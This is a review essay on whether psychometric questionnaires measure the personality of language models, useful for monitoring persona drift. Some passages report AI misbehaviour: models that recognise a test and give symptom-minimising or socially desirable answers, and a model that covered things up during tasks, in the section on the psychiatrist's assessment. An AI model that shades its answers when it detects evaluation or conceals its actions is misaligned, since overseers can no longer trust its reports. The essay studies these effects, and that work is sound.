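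These conclusions don't follow under the AMPD. A diagnosis also requires the impairments in Criterion A, which Hamalwa did not assess, and the traits Hamalwa named are too few. The AMPD's borderline disorder requires four traits from a list of seven. GPT-4 has three of them and the GPT-3.5 models have only two, because eccentricity isn't on the list. Schizotypal disorder also requires four traits, and eccentricity is the only schizotypal trait that Hamalwa named. Paranoid personality disorder is not one of the six disorders the AMPD kept.

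The trait scores are more informative than the disorder labels, but Hamalwa compared them only with human norms, not with the models' behavior.

### Eleven questionnaires in Russian

*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, November 2026) is a much larger study, which gave 22 models 11 questionnaires in Russian. The models included two Russian ones, GigaChat and Alice, and several versions of GPT and DeepSeek. Five questionnaires covered symptoms such as anxiety and depression, and three covered general personality. The others were the SD3, a hostility inventory and a test of attachment (how a person relates to those close to them). The study did not use the PID-5. Each model took each test three times at up to three temperature settings.

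The prompt told the model that it was a human taking a psychological questionnaire and asked for the first answer that came to mind. Fedorinina and colleagues chose this wording because it produced the fewest refusals and the most scorable answers. The choice is technically reasonable, but it means each model was describing an imaginary person, who may not resemble the assistant users normally talk to.

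Nearly all the models scored high on neuroticism, and most showed more anxiety than depression. Of the 21 that answered the attachment test, 17 were classified as secure. Most had raised scores for suspicion, negativism and indirect hostility. Qwen3 scored highest on aggression and Machiavellianism, while GPT-6 Luna scored fairly low on most of the dark and aggressive traits and showed no symptoms of depression. Fedorinina and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 100, which makes the models easier to compare but does not show how unusual a score would be in a person.

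One of the personality tests contains a lie scale, meant to catch people who claim virtues that hardly anyone has. Eighteen of the 22 models had raised scores on it, which Fedorinina and colleagues attribute to training that rewards safe and socially approved answers. A psychologist who saw such a score in a job applicant would distrust the flattering parts of the profile, and the same caution applies to a model's low Dark Triad score. The models' high neuroticism is harder to explain this way, because people who want to look good usually play down their anxieties.

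The researchers also asked the models to explain their answers. In one case, o4-mini wrote that it had answered 1 throughout because it had no real self to base a preference on. Another explanation described a set of identical zeros as a refusal to attribute a mental state without sufficient grounds. A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, but uniform answers would still distort the scores. The GAD-7, a common anxiety questionnaire, has seven questions scored from 0 to 3, and a total of 5 to 9 counts as mild anxiety. A model that answered 1 every time would score 7 and appear mildly anxious.

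The human comparison group was small, with fifteen people who took the tests and then gave them to the chatbot they used most. Across 40 scales, the correlation between a person's scores and their chatbot's ranged from 0.44 to 0.88. Chatbots may take on their users' personalities, but the correlations could also arise because most people and most chatbots score higher on some scales, such as openness, than on others, such as depression. In that case, any person's profile would correlate with any chatbot's. Comparing each participant with somebody else's chatbot would show how much of the correlation is specific to people and their own chatbots.

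When the researchers analysed each questionnaire separately, the correlation was 0.85 for hostility and 0.50 for the SD3, but it was not significant for any of the symptom questionnaires. The chatbots scored lower than their users on anxiety and depression, and higher on several scales of aggression and hostility.

### Models as therapy clients

*When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2025) tested models during a simulated course of psychotherapy. Under its PsAIch protocol, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini played the clients in sessions that ran for up to four weeks. In the first stage, a researcher playing the therapist asked about early years, relationships, failures and hopes, using a list of questions written for human therapists. The researcher also offered reassurance, such as "You can fully trust me as your therapist".

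Gemini and Grok responded with stories of a painful past. Gemini compared its early training to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once" and described later training as having strict parents. The researchers had not suggested these images, although asking a client about their early years invites answers like these.

In the second stage, the model stayed in the role of client and completed about 20 questionnaires. They covered anxiety, depression, obsessive-compulsive symptoms, autism, dissociation, shame and the Big Five, among other things, but none tested the AMPD traits. One of the depression scales was written for new mothers and another for elderly people. Khadangi and colleagues used the usual human cut-offs as a reference point, not to diagnose the model.

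Some runs presented the questions one at a time, and others put a whole questionnaire in one message. The table shows results on five tests for ChatGPT with extended thinking, Grok 4 Expert and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

| Test and range | ChatGPT, one at a time | ChatGPT, whole test | Grok, one at a time | Grok, whole test | Gemini, one at a time | Gemini, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, GAD-7 (0–21) | 12 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 15 | 19 |
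| Worry (16–80) | 80 | 16 | 27 | 16 | 76 | 80 |
| Obsessive-compulsive symptoms (0–72) | 24 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 65 | 53 |
| Postnatal depression (0–30) | 15 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 22 | 16 |
| Trauma-related shame (0–72) | 3 | 1 | 47 | 1 | 72 | 66 |

ChatGPT went from the highest possible worry score to the lowest. Grok's scores also fell to or near the bottom of each scale, while Gemini's stayed high. Grok's anxiety score of 7 is the total a model would get by answering 1 to every question, and at least three other combinations of model and format also produced a 7, which may be a coincidence.

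The results were also inconsistent across tests. All three models scored fairly low on neuroticism in the Big Five questionnaire, but ChatGPT and Gemini could score at or near the maximum for worry, which in people usually accompanies high neuroticism.

Khadangi and colleagues attribute the effect of showing a whole questionnaire at once to models recognising the test. When ChatGPT and Grok saw all the questions together, they often named the test and then gave answers that minimised symptoms. A single question about feeling nervous is less obviously part of a test. A few results go the other way. ChatGPT's instant mode scored 3 out of 42 on an autism screen when it saw one question at a time, and 30 when it saw the whole test.

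A revision of the paper in July 2026 added an experiment that bears on this explanation. In 100 sessions, the researchers gave the GAD-7 one question at a time and varied only the therapist's manner:

- A warm therapist, who built up trust, got an average score of 13.1.
- A therapist who restated each answer in the style of cognitive therapy got 14.0.
- A neutral interviewer got 0.04.
- A therapist who declined to engage emotionally got 0, apart from one session in which the model refused to answer.

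By human standards, GAD-7 scores indicated moderate or severe anxiety in 80% of the sessions with the warm therapist and 96% of those with the cognitive therapist. None of the neutral or emotionally distant sessions indicated even mild anxiety. The models correctly named the test in all 100 sessions, including those with high scores, so recognition alone cannot explain the low scores. It could still contribute, because a model that can name a test when asked may not have treated it as a test while answering.

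A broader explanation is that the model continues whatever scene it is in. It answers as a troubled client in a warm therapy session, but as an AI system reporting no symptoms in a neutral interview or a full questionnaire. If so, a score describes the persona that the conversation has produced, and no single score describes the model. Researchers using these scores to measure drift would have to keep the interviewer's manner constant, or the interviewer might cause the drift they were trying to detect.

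Khadangi and colleagues believe that these changes hide a more stable pattern, which they call an "alignment conflict schema". They counted how often the models' answers touched on 11 themes, including training, constraints, evaluation, punishment and shame. In one experiment, the models could see the whole conversation in some sessions, while in others each question was put in a fresh chat. The first answers averaged 2.33 themes in both kinds of session, so the stories did not depend on the model building on its earlier answers. The themes also persisted when the researchers contradicted the story, and when they replaced therapy with a performance review.

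However, the count is weak evidence of anything like distress, because a plain factual account of how developers train and restrict a language model would include several of the themes. When the researchers told the models to use the third person and unemotional language, shame disappeared from all 175 answers, yet the overall theme score hardly changed. The subject matter therefore seems to be stable, while the distress depends on the framing.

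### Claude's refusal

Khadangi and colleagues also tried PsAIch on Claude, which refused to play the client. It turned the conversation towards the researchers' wellbeing and declined to answer the questionnaires as if they described its own inner life. The researchers treat this as a negative control, since it shows that therapy questions do not always draw such stories out of a large model.

Claude's refusals don't show how it compares with the other three models on any test. A refusal is a missing score, and counting it as 0 would make Claude look like the healthiest of the four, even though a different prompt might have produced answers like Gemini's. Leaving Claude out is also a problem, because the comparison then covers only the models that played the part. Fedorinina and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the prompt that produced the fewest refusals, but that prompt asked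 every model to be someone else.

The researchers asked models to act as therapy clients and worked to keep them in that role, so the distressed characters in PsAIch are induced personas, not cases of drift. Claude refused the role and kept its default character under the same pressure. A developer worried about personas might reasonably care more about this refusal than about an anxiety score, although a model that resists the role of therapy client can still give way to some other role.

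### Twenty hours with a psychiatrist

Claude models do not always refuse this kind of conversation. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic had an external psychiatrist assess an early version of the model over about 20 hours. The psychiatrist used a psychodynamic approach, in which the client says whatever comes to mind and the clinician looks for hidden conflicts and habitual ways of handling them. The sessions lasted half an hour, three or four times a week. Each four-to-six-hour block of sessions was one continuous conversation, and the model had no memory of earlier blocks.

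The psychiatrist concluded that the model had a "relatively healthy neurotic organization". In psychodynamic theory, neurotic organisation is the mildest of three levels of disturbance, followed by borderline and psychotic. Clinicians assign the level by judging whether a person has a coherent identity, how mature their psychological defences are, and how firmly they stay in touch with reality. "Borderline" here refers to a broad level of functioning, not to borderline personality disorder.

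The model showed excellent reality testing and high impulse control, but also exaggerated worry and constant self-monitoring. Its main concerns were aloneness and the discontinuity of its existence, uncertainty about its identity, and a compulsion to perform and earn its worth. The only feature suggesting borderline organisation was mild identity diffusion, an unclear or unstable sense of who one is. The psychiatrist found no severe personality disturbance or psychosis.

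This is closer to a Criterion A judgement than to a trait score. The PID-5 adds up ratings of particular habits, whereas the psychiatrist judged how well the whole personality held together and how it dealt with another person. Most of the findings fit one of the four elements of Criterion A:

- Identity: mild diffusion, and doubt about whether its experience was authentic or a performance.
- Self-direction: consistent values and an excellent capacity for reflection.
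- Empathy: close attention to the therapist's every word, although attention is not the same as understanding.
- Intimacy: a conflict between wanting to connect with the user and fearing dependence.

The psychiatrist did not give formal Criterion A ratings, but these findings would probably fall short of a diagnosis. Hamalwa's study, by contrast, reported detailed trait scores but did not judge impairment.

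Anthropic calls the assessment exploratory. It rests on one clinician's reading of one early version of the model. The same system card also includes 259 interviews with two other early versions, conducted by Eleos AI Research, which studies the welfare of AI systems. Eleos reported that the model was calm about its short-lived existence, which the psychiatrist had listed among its core concerns. The different versions and interview methods may both have contributed to the difference in findings. A psychodynamic clinician looks for conflict under a calm surface, and the PsAIch experiments show how strongly an interviewer's manner can change what a model reports.

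Eleos also found that the model's statements about itself closely followed the part on Claude's nature in Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants the model to have. A patient's coherent account of their values is good evidence of a healthy identity, but the model's account may partly show that it learned Anthropic's description.

The psychiatrist also designed a test with 400 emotionally charged prompts aimed at eight defences, such as denial, projection and rationalisation, and 75 control prompts. Another Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, scored the responses against a clinical rubric and found a defence in 2% of Mythos Preview's responses. Among earlier models, the rate was 15% for Claude Opus 4, 11% for Opus 4.1, and 4% for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The most common defence was intellectualisation, which means thinking excessively to avoid uncomfortable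 feelings.

The decline might reflect a healthier personality, or newer models may have become better at answering emotional messages in ways that another Claude model rates highly. The test used single messages, so it could not measure how the model behaves when a user keeps pressing the same subject.

The psychiatrist observed no unethical or antisocial behaviour and predicted that the model would probably evaluate its own behaviour accurately. But Anthropic found that the model covered things up during other tasks. Both findings can be right, because a therapy session gives a model no task to cheat on and little reason to cover anything up.

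## Are the test scores stable, and do they have a human structure?

ChatGPT's worry score fell from 80 to 16 when Khadangi and colleagues showed it the whole questionnaire instead of one question at a time. Psychologists would not interpret a person's test score if it changed this much with the format. They expect a test to give consistent results, its questions to group into the traits it is supposed to measure, and its scores to mean the same thing in everyone they compare. Several teams have checked whether personality tests meet these standards when given to language models, mostly using tests of the Big Five and the Dark Triad.

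### Reliability, factor structure and measurement invariance

Reliability is consistency. A person who scores 1.5 on antagonism in March should score about 1.5 in April, and their answers to questions about the same trait should roughly agree. The usual measure of that second kind of agreement is Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form it depends on the number of questions, k, and their average correlation, r:

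α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The PID-5's deceitfulness facet has 10 questions. If they correlate at 0.3 on average, Cronbach's alpha is (10 × 0.3) / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 0.81, which most psychologists would accept. But calculating correlations requires respondents who differ. A model that gives the same answers every time has no variation to analyse, so researchers have to create some, and their results depend heavily on how they do it.

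Factor structure is the pattern of which answers rise and fall together. Suppose a test measures antagonism by asking whether people lie easily and use others, and negative affectivity by asking whether they worry a lot and panic quickly. If the answers group into those two pairs, factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such groups, will find two factors. If all four answers rise and fall together in language models, it will find only one, and separate scores for antagonism and negative affectivity would measure the same thing.

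Measurement invariance means that the same level of a trait produces the same answers in two groups. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI needs tests of its own, explains it in terms of a simple model of how a trait produces an answer, which can be written as

x = τ + λθ + ε

Here x is the answer, θ is the respondent's true level of the trait, and ε is noise. The loading λ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and the intercept τ is the answer expected when θ is 0. Strong invariance requires λ and τ to be the same in both groups.

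Among healthy Hungarians, an antagonism score of 1.5 was about two standard deviations above the mean. If θ is measured in standard deviations, this corresponds roughly to τ = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, so a score of 1.5 means θ = 2. A model that tends to agree with everything might have τ = 1.5, in which case the same score would mean θ = 0, an average level of antagonism. If the model's λ were 0, its score would carry no information about antagonism. A human cut-off therefore can't be applied to a model unless somebody has shown that the test works the same way in both.

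Even between groups of people, psychologists check that a test measures the same traits in the same way, which is called measurement invariance. *Measurement invariance of the Personality Inventory for DSM-5 across sex* found that the PID-5 works the same way in men and women, but with the three-facet scoring method this held only after adjusting for a link between emotional lability and impulsivity in men. Even when a test is invariant, one group's norms may not suit another. *Cross-cultural Study of the Personality Inventory for the DSM-5 (PID-5)* supports invariance between Emirati and Portuguese patients, yet the Emirati patients averaged 1.33 on grandiosity and the Portuguese patients 0.89, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

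### Evidence from prompted profiles

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, made the best case so far for giving personality tests to models. To create the variation they needed, they simulated 1,250 respondents for each of 18 models, using a different prompt for each respondent. The prompts covered every combination of 50 short self-descriptions (such as "I like to remodel homes"), five ways to introduce the question and five answer formats.

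Every simulated respondent took two Big Five tests, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI), plus 11 tests of related matters such as aggression and creativity. The researchers showed the model one statement at a time and took the rating it gave the highest probability as its answer.

If both Big Five tests work, a simulated respondent who scores as extraverted on one should also score as extraverted on the other. The correlation between the two tests, averaged across the five traits, was 0.90 for both GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM model, a Google model trained to follow instructions. It was between 0.80 and 0.87 for most other medium and large models with such training, and between −0.01 and 0.05 for base models, which have only learned to predict text. In the larger models, respondents who scored as more agreeable also scored as less aggressive, as people do.

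The evidence that the tests distinguish between traits is weaker. Serapio-García and colleagues required convergent correlations, between scores for the same trait on different tests, to exceed correlations between mismatched traits, such as extraversion on one test and agreeableness on the other, by at least 0.40 on average. GPT-4o passed with a gap of 0.48, while GPT-3.5 Turbo failed with 0.28. Even GPT-4o's gap implies that its mismatched traits correlated at about 0.42 on average, ignoring sign, whereas the Big Five are only weakly correlated in people. *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, the version published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025, describes the measurements as reliable and valid for "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations".

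The closest study of a clinical test used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI-2), which has 567 true-or-false statements. In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) gave 41 models parts of the test, including scales for depression, anger and antisocial practices. The models answered as 100 everyday characters, with or without an added description that raised or lowered one trait. Internal consistency (alpha) was around 0.8 for most models, about the same as in people. Among the models used to check validity, strong descriptions moved the scores of the large instruction-tuned ones in the expected direction 98% to 100% of the time.

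The MMPI-2 also has scales for detecting careless or biased answers. They flagged Falcon-7B, a small model that answered "true" to 96% of the statements. But the models' average scores differed so much from human averages that Vasiliuk and colleagues calculated new norms from the models' scores.

The success of the descriptions shows only that the scores follow a character the prompt describes. The strong description for depression includes "I negatively evaluate my own prospects", so a model only has to match a gloomy test statement to a gloomy character.

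### Scenarios instead of self-description

Another approach is to ask models to choose between pieces of advice instead of describing themselves. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) did this with a test called TRAIT. They argued that a general statement such as "I'm outgoing and sociable" reveals little about what a model does with a real request, and that models often refuse to rate such statements.

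Lee and colleagues started from the 71 statements of the BFI and the SD3. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 more specific descriptions and then, using a large database of everyday situations, into 8,000 scenarios. Each scenario has four answers, two typical of someone high on the trait and two of someone low on it. In one extraversion item, a user walks to clear their mind but finds that inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful. The options include walking alone and inviting a new friend to a mindfulness class. Two psychology professionals identified the high and low answers correctly in 97.5% of a sample of 200 items.

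Across eight models, TRAIT's dark-trait scenarios did much better than the SD3:

| Average over eight models | SD3 | TRAIT, Dark Triad items |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, open-ended answers | 45.7% | 3.3% |
| Answers changed by reversing the options | 66.5% | 28.2% |
| Answers changed by rewording the question | 27.3% | 16.8% |

Part of the gain in stability may come from the scoring, because a choice between high and low can change in fewer ways than a rating on a five-point scale. On the Big Five, TRAIT was no more robust to rewording than the BFI. It has still become a common choice for testing dark traits. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (September 2026) adopted it on the grounds that human questionnaires are unreliable for LLMs, which are so sensitive to prompts and item order.

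The scenarios also show how much a model's apparent personality depends on context. Each of the 1,600 descriptions led to five scenarios, and for two of the eight traits the models' answers split three to two more than half the time. For narcissism, the models chose the same level in all five scenarios 61% of the time. Lee and colleagues point out that people also behave differently in different situations. These differences largely average out over so many items, but they would average out much less in a 27-item test. None of their quality checks tests whether the eight traits form separate factors in the models' answers.

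### Scores that move with order and wording

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues ran the largest test of stability, PERSIST, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They collected over two million responses from 25 open models, using the BFI and the SD3 with 250 question orders and 100 rewordings. Most experiments ran at temperature 0, where a model gives its most probable answer, so changes in the prompt caused most of the variation.

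Larger models answered more consistently, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 for individual questions on a five-point scale. Reasoning before answering might seem likely to help, but models that did so mostly varied more. Keeping earlier questions and answers in context could also greatly increase variation in small models. Tosato and colleagues rewrote the questionnaires to suit language models, for example by replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", but the answers were about as unstable as with the originals.

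How much this variation affects a trait score depends on whether the answers shift in the same direction. An SD3 trait score is the mean of nine answers. If each answer varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the errors partly cancel, and the mean has a standard deviation of 0.3 / √9 = 0.1. If a new order shifts all nine answers together, the standard deviation of the mean stays at 0.3. PERSIST reports that reordering alone can cause large shifts in measured personality, so a monitor that found a rise of 0.2 in Machiavellianism would first have to rule out question order as the cause. Prompts meant to produce misaligned personas also tended to increase the variation, so scores may be noisiest for the personas a monitor most needs to recognise.

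Smaller studies of older models found similar problems. *Personality testing of large language models* (Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, 2024) tested seven models on two occasions. Llama 3 and GPT-4o gave more consistent answers across the two occasions than GPT-4 and Gemini did, and consistency also varied with the questionnaire. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that four models were generally less consistent than people across reworded versions of the same tests. Stability alone would not be enough, since *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2026) found that tests of sexism, racism and morality were moderately reliable, but their scores did not match the models' behaviour.

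Serapio-García and colleagues avoided the effect of question order by showing each statement separately. This is a sensible way to get a clean score, but a chatbot in use always has the earlier conversation in its input. That conversation will affect any test given partway through it, while a test given in a fresh window may miss drift that happened during the conversation.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

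Many questionnaires include reversed statements, such as "I am introverted" in a test of extraversion, to catch people who agree with everything. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often agree with both a statement and its reverse. The paper measured this by flipping the answers to reversed statements and subtracting their average from the average of the ordinary answers. Someone who rates both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted" as 4 out of 5 gets 4 − (6 − 4) = 2, while a consistent person gets about 0.

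Over a million people averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. GPT-4 scored higher than 89% of the people, which is unusual but within the human range.

These models are obsolete, but Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found a broader version of the problem in 56 models, including GPT-5.4 and recent Claude models. Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale whatever the statement was, and others towards the low end. Two averages are enough to separate this bias from the trait. If F is the average answer to ordinary statements, R is the average answer to reversed ones before flipping, and m is the middle of the scale, then

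trait = m + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent with F = 4 and R = 2 has a trait level of 4 and no bias. One with F = 4 and R = 4 has a trait level of 3, the midpoint of the scale, and a bias of 1. A test without reversed statements would give both a trait level of 4.

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO to the models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed that they worry tended to disagree that they keep their cool, so their averages for the two kinds of neuroticism statement correlated at −0.82. Across models, the correlation was +0.68. Under their assumptions, the share of variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ) / 2, where ρ is this correlation, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, the share ranged from 9% to 16% in people and from 81% to 90% in models. Five models gave the same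 number for every statement, but excluding them did not change the pattern. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones but more biased than the average person.

This bias towards agreeing can make a bad test look reliable, because a model that tends to agree will answer consistently when all the statements point the same way. Across 29 scales and tasks, alpha in models reached 0.85 to 0.96 when few or no items were reversed, and fell to around zero or below when about half were.

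The instruments most relevant to harmful personas are vulnerable to this. The SD3 reverses only 5 of its 27 statements. A model that answered 4 to everything would average (22 × 4 + 5 × 2) / 27 = 3.63 across the three dark traits, and one that answered 2 to everything would average 2.37. The PID-5 also reverses few of its statements. Hamalwa found a wide gap between two versions of GPT-3.5, but a gap like this would appear if one version leaned towards high ratings and the other towards low ones. The two versions may still differ in their traits, but the published scores are poor evidence that they do.

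### Whether the traits separate

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five test to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92, so a model's score on any of them closely predicted its scores on the other three.

Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that instruction tuning moved scores towards socially desirable traits. This may explain part of the merging. If tuning raises agreeableness and conscientiousness and lowers neuroticism, these scores will move together across models that have had different amounts of it. Comparing models on several "traits" would then mostly rank them by how desirable their answers are.

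There is less evidence on dark traits, and it comes from old models. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, gave three GPT models a 42-item test of dark traits about 400 times each. Factor analysis was impossible for all three, because GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer every time to some questions and the other two models' answers to different questions had too little in common. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty on average. This is weak evidence that it is sadistic, because its answers couldn't be factor analysed and its dark-trait scores rose with its score for honesty and humility. The correlation was about 0.4, whereas in people the correlations ranged from −0.33 to −0.57.

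However, Peereboom and colleagues varied only the temperature, so most of the differences between runs were probably random. One person who took the same test 400 times might not produce a sensible factor structure either, a problem the researchers acknowledge.

Giving the model different characters should be a fairer test, but the results are mixed. Sühr and colleagues used 100 personas and found no clean grouping into five factors in any of their three models. Newer models may do better. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found that Big Five statements grouped by trait in several recent models, including gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3.5 Plus, and almost always stayed in the same group when the researchers resampled the data.

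Even when test items group correctly into traits, the resulting profiles can be unrealistic if the traits don't relate to each other as they do in people. In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo answer a ten-item test as Italian students and compared its answers with those of 111 real students. Adding details such as age, field of study and housing made the simulated students more varied, but reduced the similarity between the model's correlations and the human ones from 0.37 to 0.08. The test was short and the human sample small, so the exact figures may not mean much. Still, they offer a plausible explanation, which is that a model may answer each question from whichever cue in the prompt seems relevant, without the personal history that connects a person's traits.

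### Variation within a model and between models

The favourable and unfavourable findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers often measured different kinds of variation. Suppose two models each take two extraversion tests as a shy archivist, an ordinary clerk and an outgoing salesman, and each model scores 2, 3 and 4 on both tests. The tests agree perfectly within each model, but both models average 3, so none of the variation lies between them. Serapio-García and colleagues measured agreement between tests across 1,250 prompted profiles of one model at a time, while Zierahn and colleagues looked for differences among 244 models. The first team's convergent correlation of 0.90 is therefore compatible with the second team's finding that 3% of the variance lies between models.

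Ranking models, as in the result that Qwen3 has the highest Machiavellianism of 22 models, depends on variation between models, where the evidence is weakest. Persona drift is a change within one model, so a test that is useless for ranking models might still detect it. The prompted profiles are therefore more relevant to monitoring, but they come from characters described in the prompt, and a drifting model has no description to match.

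This leaves the question of structure open. Sühr and colleagues also varied personas within each model and did not find the five factors. Serapio-García and colleagues mostly compared total scores from two tests and examined the factor structure only in an exploratory appendix analysis. The use of newer models may explain some of the disagreement, but nobody has shown that these models separate the clinical traits.

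### What a PID-5 validation would need

Nobody appears to have validated the PID-5 for language models, and Hamalwa did not test whether it worked in the GPT models. *Psychometric study of the brazilian version of the personality inventory for DSM-5* (Barchi-Ferreira and Osório, 2022) validated the questionnaire in people by giving it to 730 Brazilians along with a Big Five test, and repeating it after 30 days. Internal consistency (alpha) was at least 0.82 for every domain but only 0.51 for the weakest facet, so some facet scores are unreliable even in people.

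To validate the PID-5 for models, researchers would first have to decide what counts as a respondent. To compare models, they would need hundreds of them, but to detect drift they would need one model in many conversations, including some where its character changed without a prompt telling it to. They would also need to rewrite the statements, which cover such things as intimacy and perception. Zierahn and colleagues found that Big Five statements written for people did not describe models adequately, although adapted ones could. About half of the statements should be reverse-worded, so that a tendency to agree is not mistaken for pathology.

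The researchers would then have to show that scores stay stable when the order of the questions, their wording and the surrounding conversation change in ways that shouldn't matter. They would also have to test whether the 25 facets form five domains, and whether antagonism and disinhibition can be told apart, since the two are strongly correlated even in people. Finally, they would have to compare the domains with other measures of the same traits, preferably ones that don't rely on the model's self-reports.

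Using human cut-offs would also require invariance between people and models. A drift monitor could avoid that requirement by comparing a model only with its own earlier scores. It would measure how much antagonism had risen since the start of a conversation, not whether the model was more antagonistic than most people.

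## Do the scores predict behaviour, and can a model fake them?

A rise in a model's antagonism score is a useful warning only if the model then behaves more antagonistically. Psychologists use the term criterion validity for how well a test score predicts something outside the test. Personality questionnaires do this reasonably well for humans. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), a paper on controlling how models behave, notes that long-term studies link Big Five scores to mortality, divorce and occupational attainment. *Maladaptive personality traits may link childhood trauma history to current internalizing symptoms* reports that PID-5 traits are highly stable and predict how well people function later.

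Forecasts of a single kind of act are much weaker. According to Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20 in people. If both are normally distributed, the chance that someone above the median on the trait is also above the median on the behaviour is

p = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

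A correlation of 0 gives 50%, 0.20 gives 56% and 0.40 gives 63%. A questionnaire would not have to predict a model's behaviour very well to be as accurate as questionnaires are for people.

### The Personality Illusion

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then put them through tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

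- Risk-taking: the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
- Social bias: the model pairs names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- Honesty: the model answers factual questions, half of them about invented things, and rates its confidence twice. One score compares its confidence with its accuracy, and another compares the two ratings.
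- Sycophancy: the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion. The score records whether it switches.

Each model went through every task 27 times, with different system prompts, temperatures and random seeds. For each model and behavioural score, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₆x₆ + u + w + ε

Here y is the behaviour, and the x values are the six self-reported traits. The terms u and w account for the effect of each temperature and system prompt on the behaviour, so that the β values reflect only the traits. Han and colleagues then checked whether each β had the sign expected from research on humans. For example, more extraverted people take more risks, so β should be positive for extraversion and risk-taking.

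The share of signs that matched ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness. If a trait is unrelated to a behaviour, its β is equally likely to be positive or negative, so about half the signs will match by chance. The confidence interval for every trait included 50%.

A single model's result can differ from 50% by more than this through chance alone. Six traits and five scores make 30 pairs, or slightly fewer where human research predicts no clear direction. If the signs were 30 independent coin flips, a model would match the predicted direction in about 32% to 68% of pairs 95% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64%) and GPT-4o (68%) are within that range, while the largest Qwen model (82%) is well above it. Larger models may be somewhat more coherent, but one clear case out of 12 is weak evidence.

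Counting only whether each link is positive or negative ignores its strength, so a few real links could be hidden among many random ones. But only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and just 52% of those ran in the same direction as in humans. The training that turns a base model into an assistant had also made the questionnaire profiles steadier and more human-like, so a steady, human-like profile is not evidence that it predicts behaviour. Prompting a model to be agreeable sharply raised its self-reported agreeableness but barely changed its sycophancy. Researchers find the same gap between self-report and behaviour when they steer a model's activations.

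The design made it hard to detect a correlation between scores and behaviour. The 27 runs differed mainly in random sampling and minor prompt changes, which may produce little real variation in personality. The questionnaire and the tasks also took place in separate conversations.

### Asking about the specific behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and several of the same colleagues ran a follow-up in 2026 with 11 models that addressed both the choice of questionnaire and the separate conversations. Alongside the Big Five, they used items about the exact behaviour they would test, such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, stated intentions of this kind correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

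| Behaviour | Correlation with self-report, same conversation | Correlation with self-report, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questions and tasks were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour across honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking, about as high as in people. The best Big Five traits had correlations of 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks. When the questions and tasks were in separate conversations, the correlation disappeared in nine of the 11 models.

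In the sycophancy test, the models reported similar intentions in both set-ups, but their behaviour in one did not correlate with their behaviour in the other (a correlation of −0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that having the questionnaire in view changed how the models acted. A monitor that stopped a conversation to ask about manipulation might therefore change the behaviour it was meant to predict, and a good correlation between the model's answers and its later behaviour would then partly reflect the interruption.

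Models that reported a stronger intention to be unbiased showed more implicit bias, making more stereotyped pairings. The self-reported score could still be useful to someone who knew beforehand that the relationship was reversed, but a developer who took it at face value would favour the more biased model.

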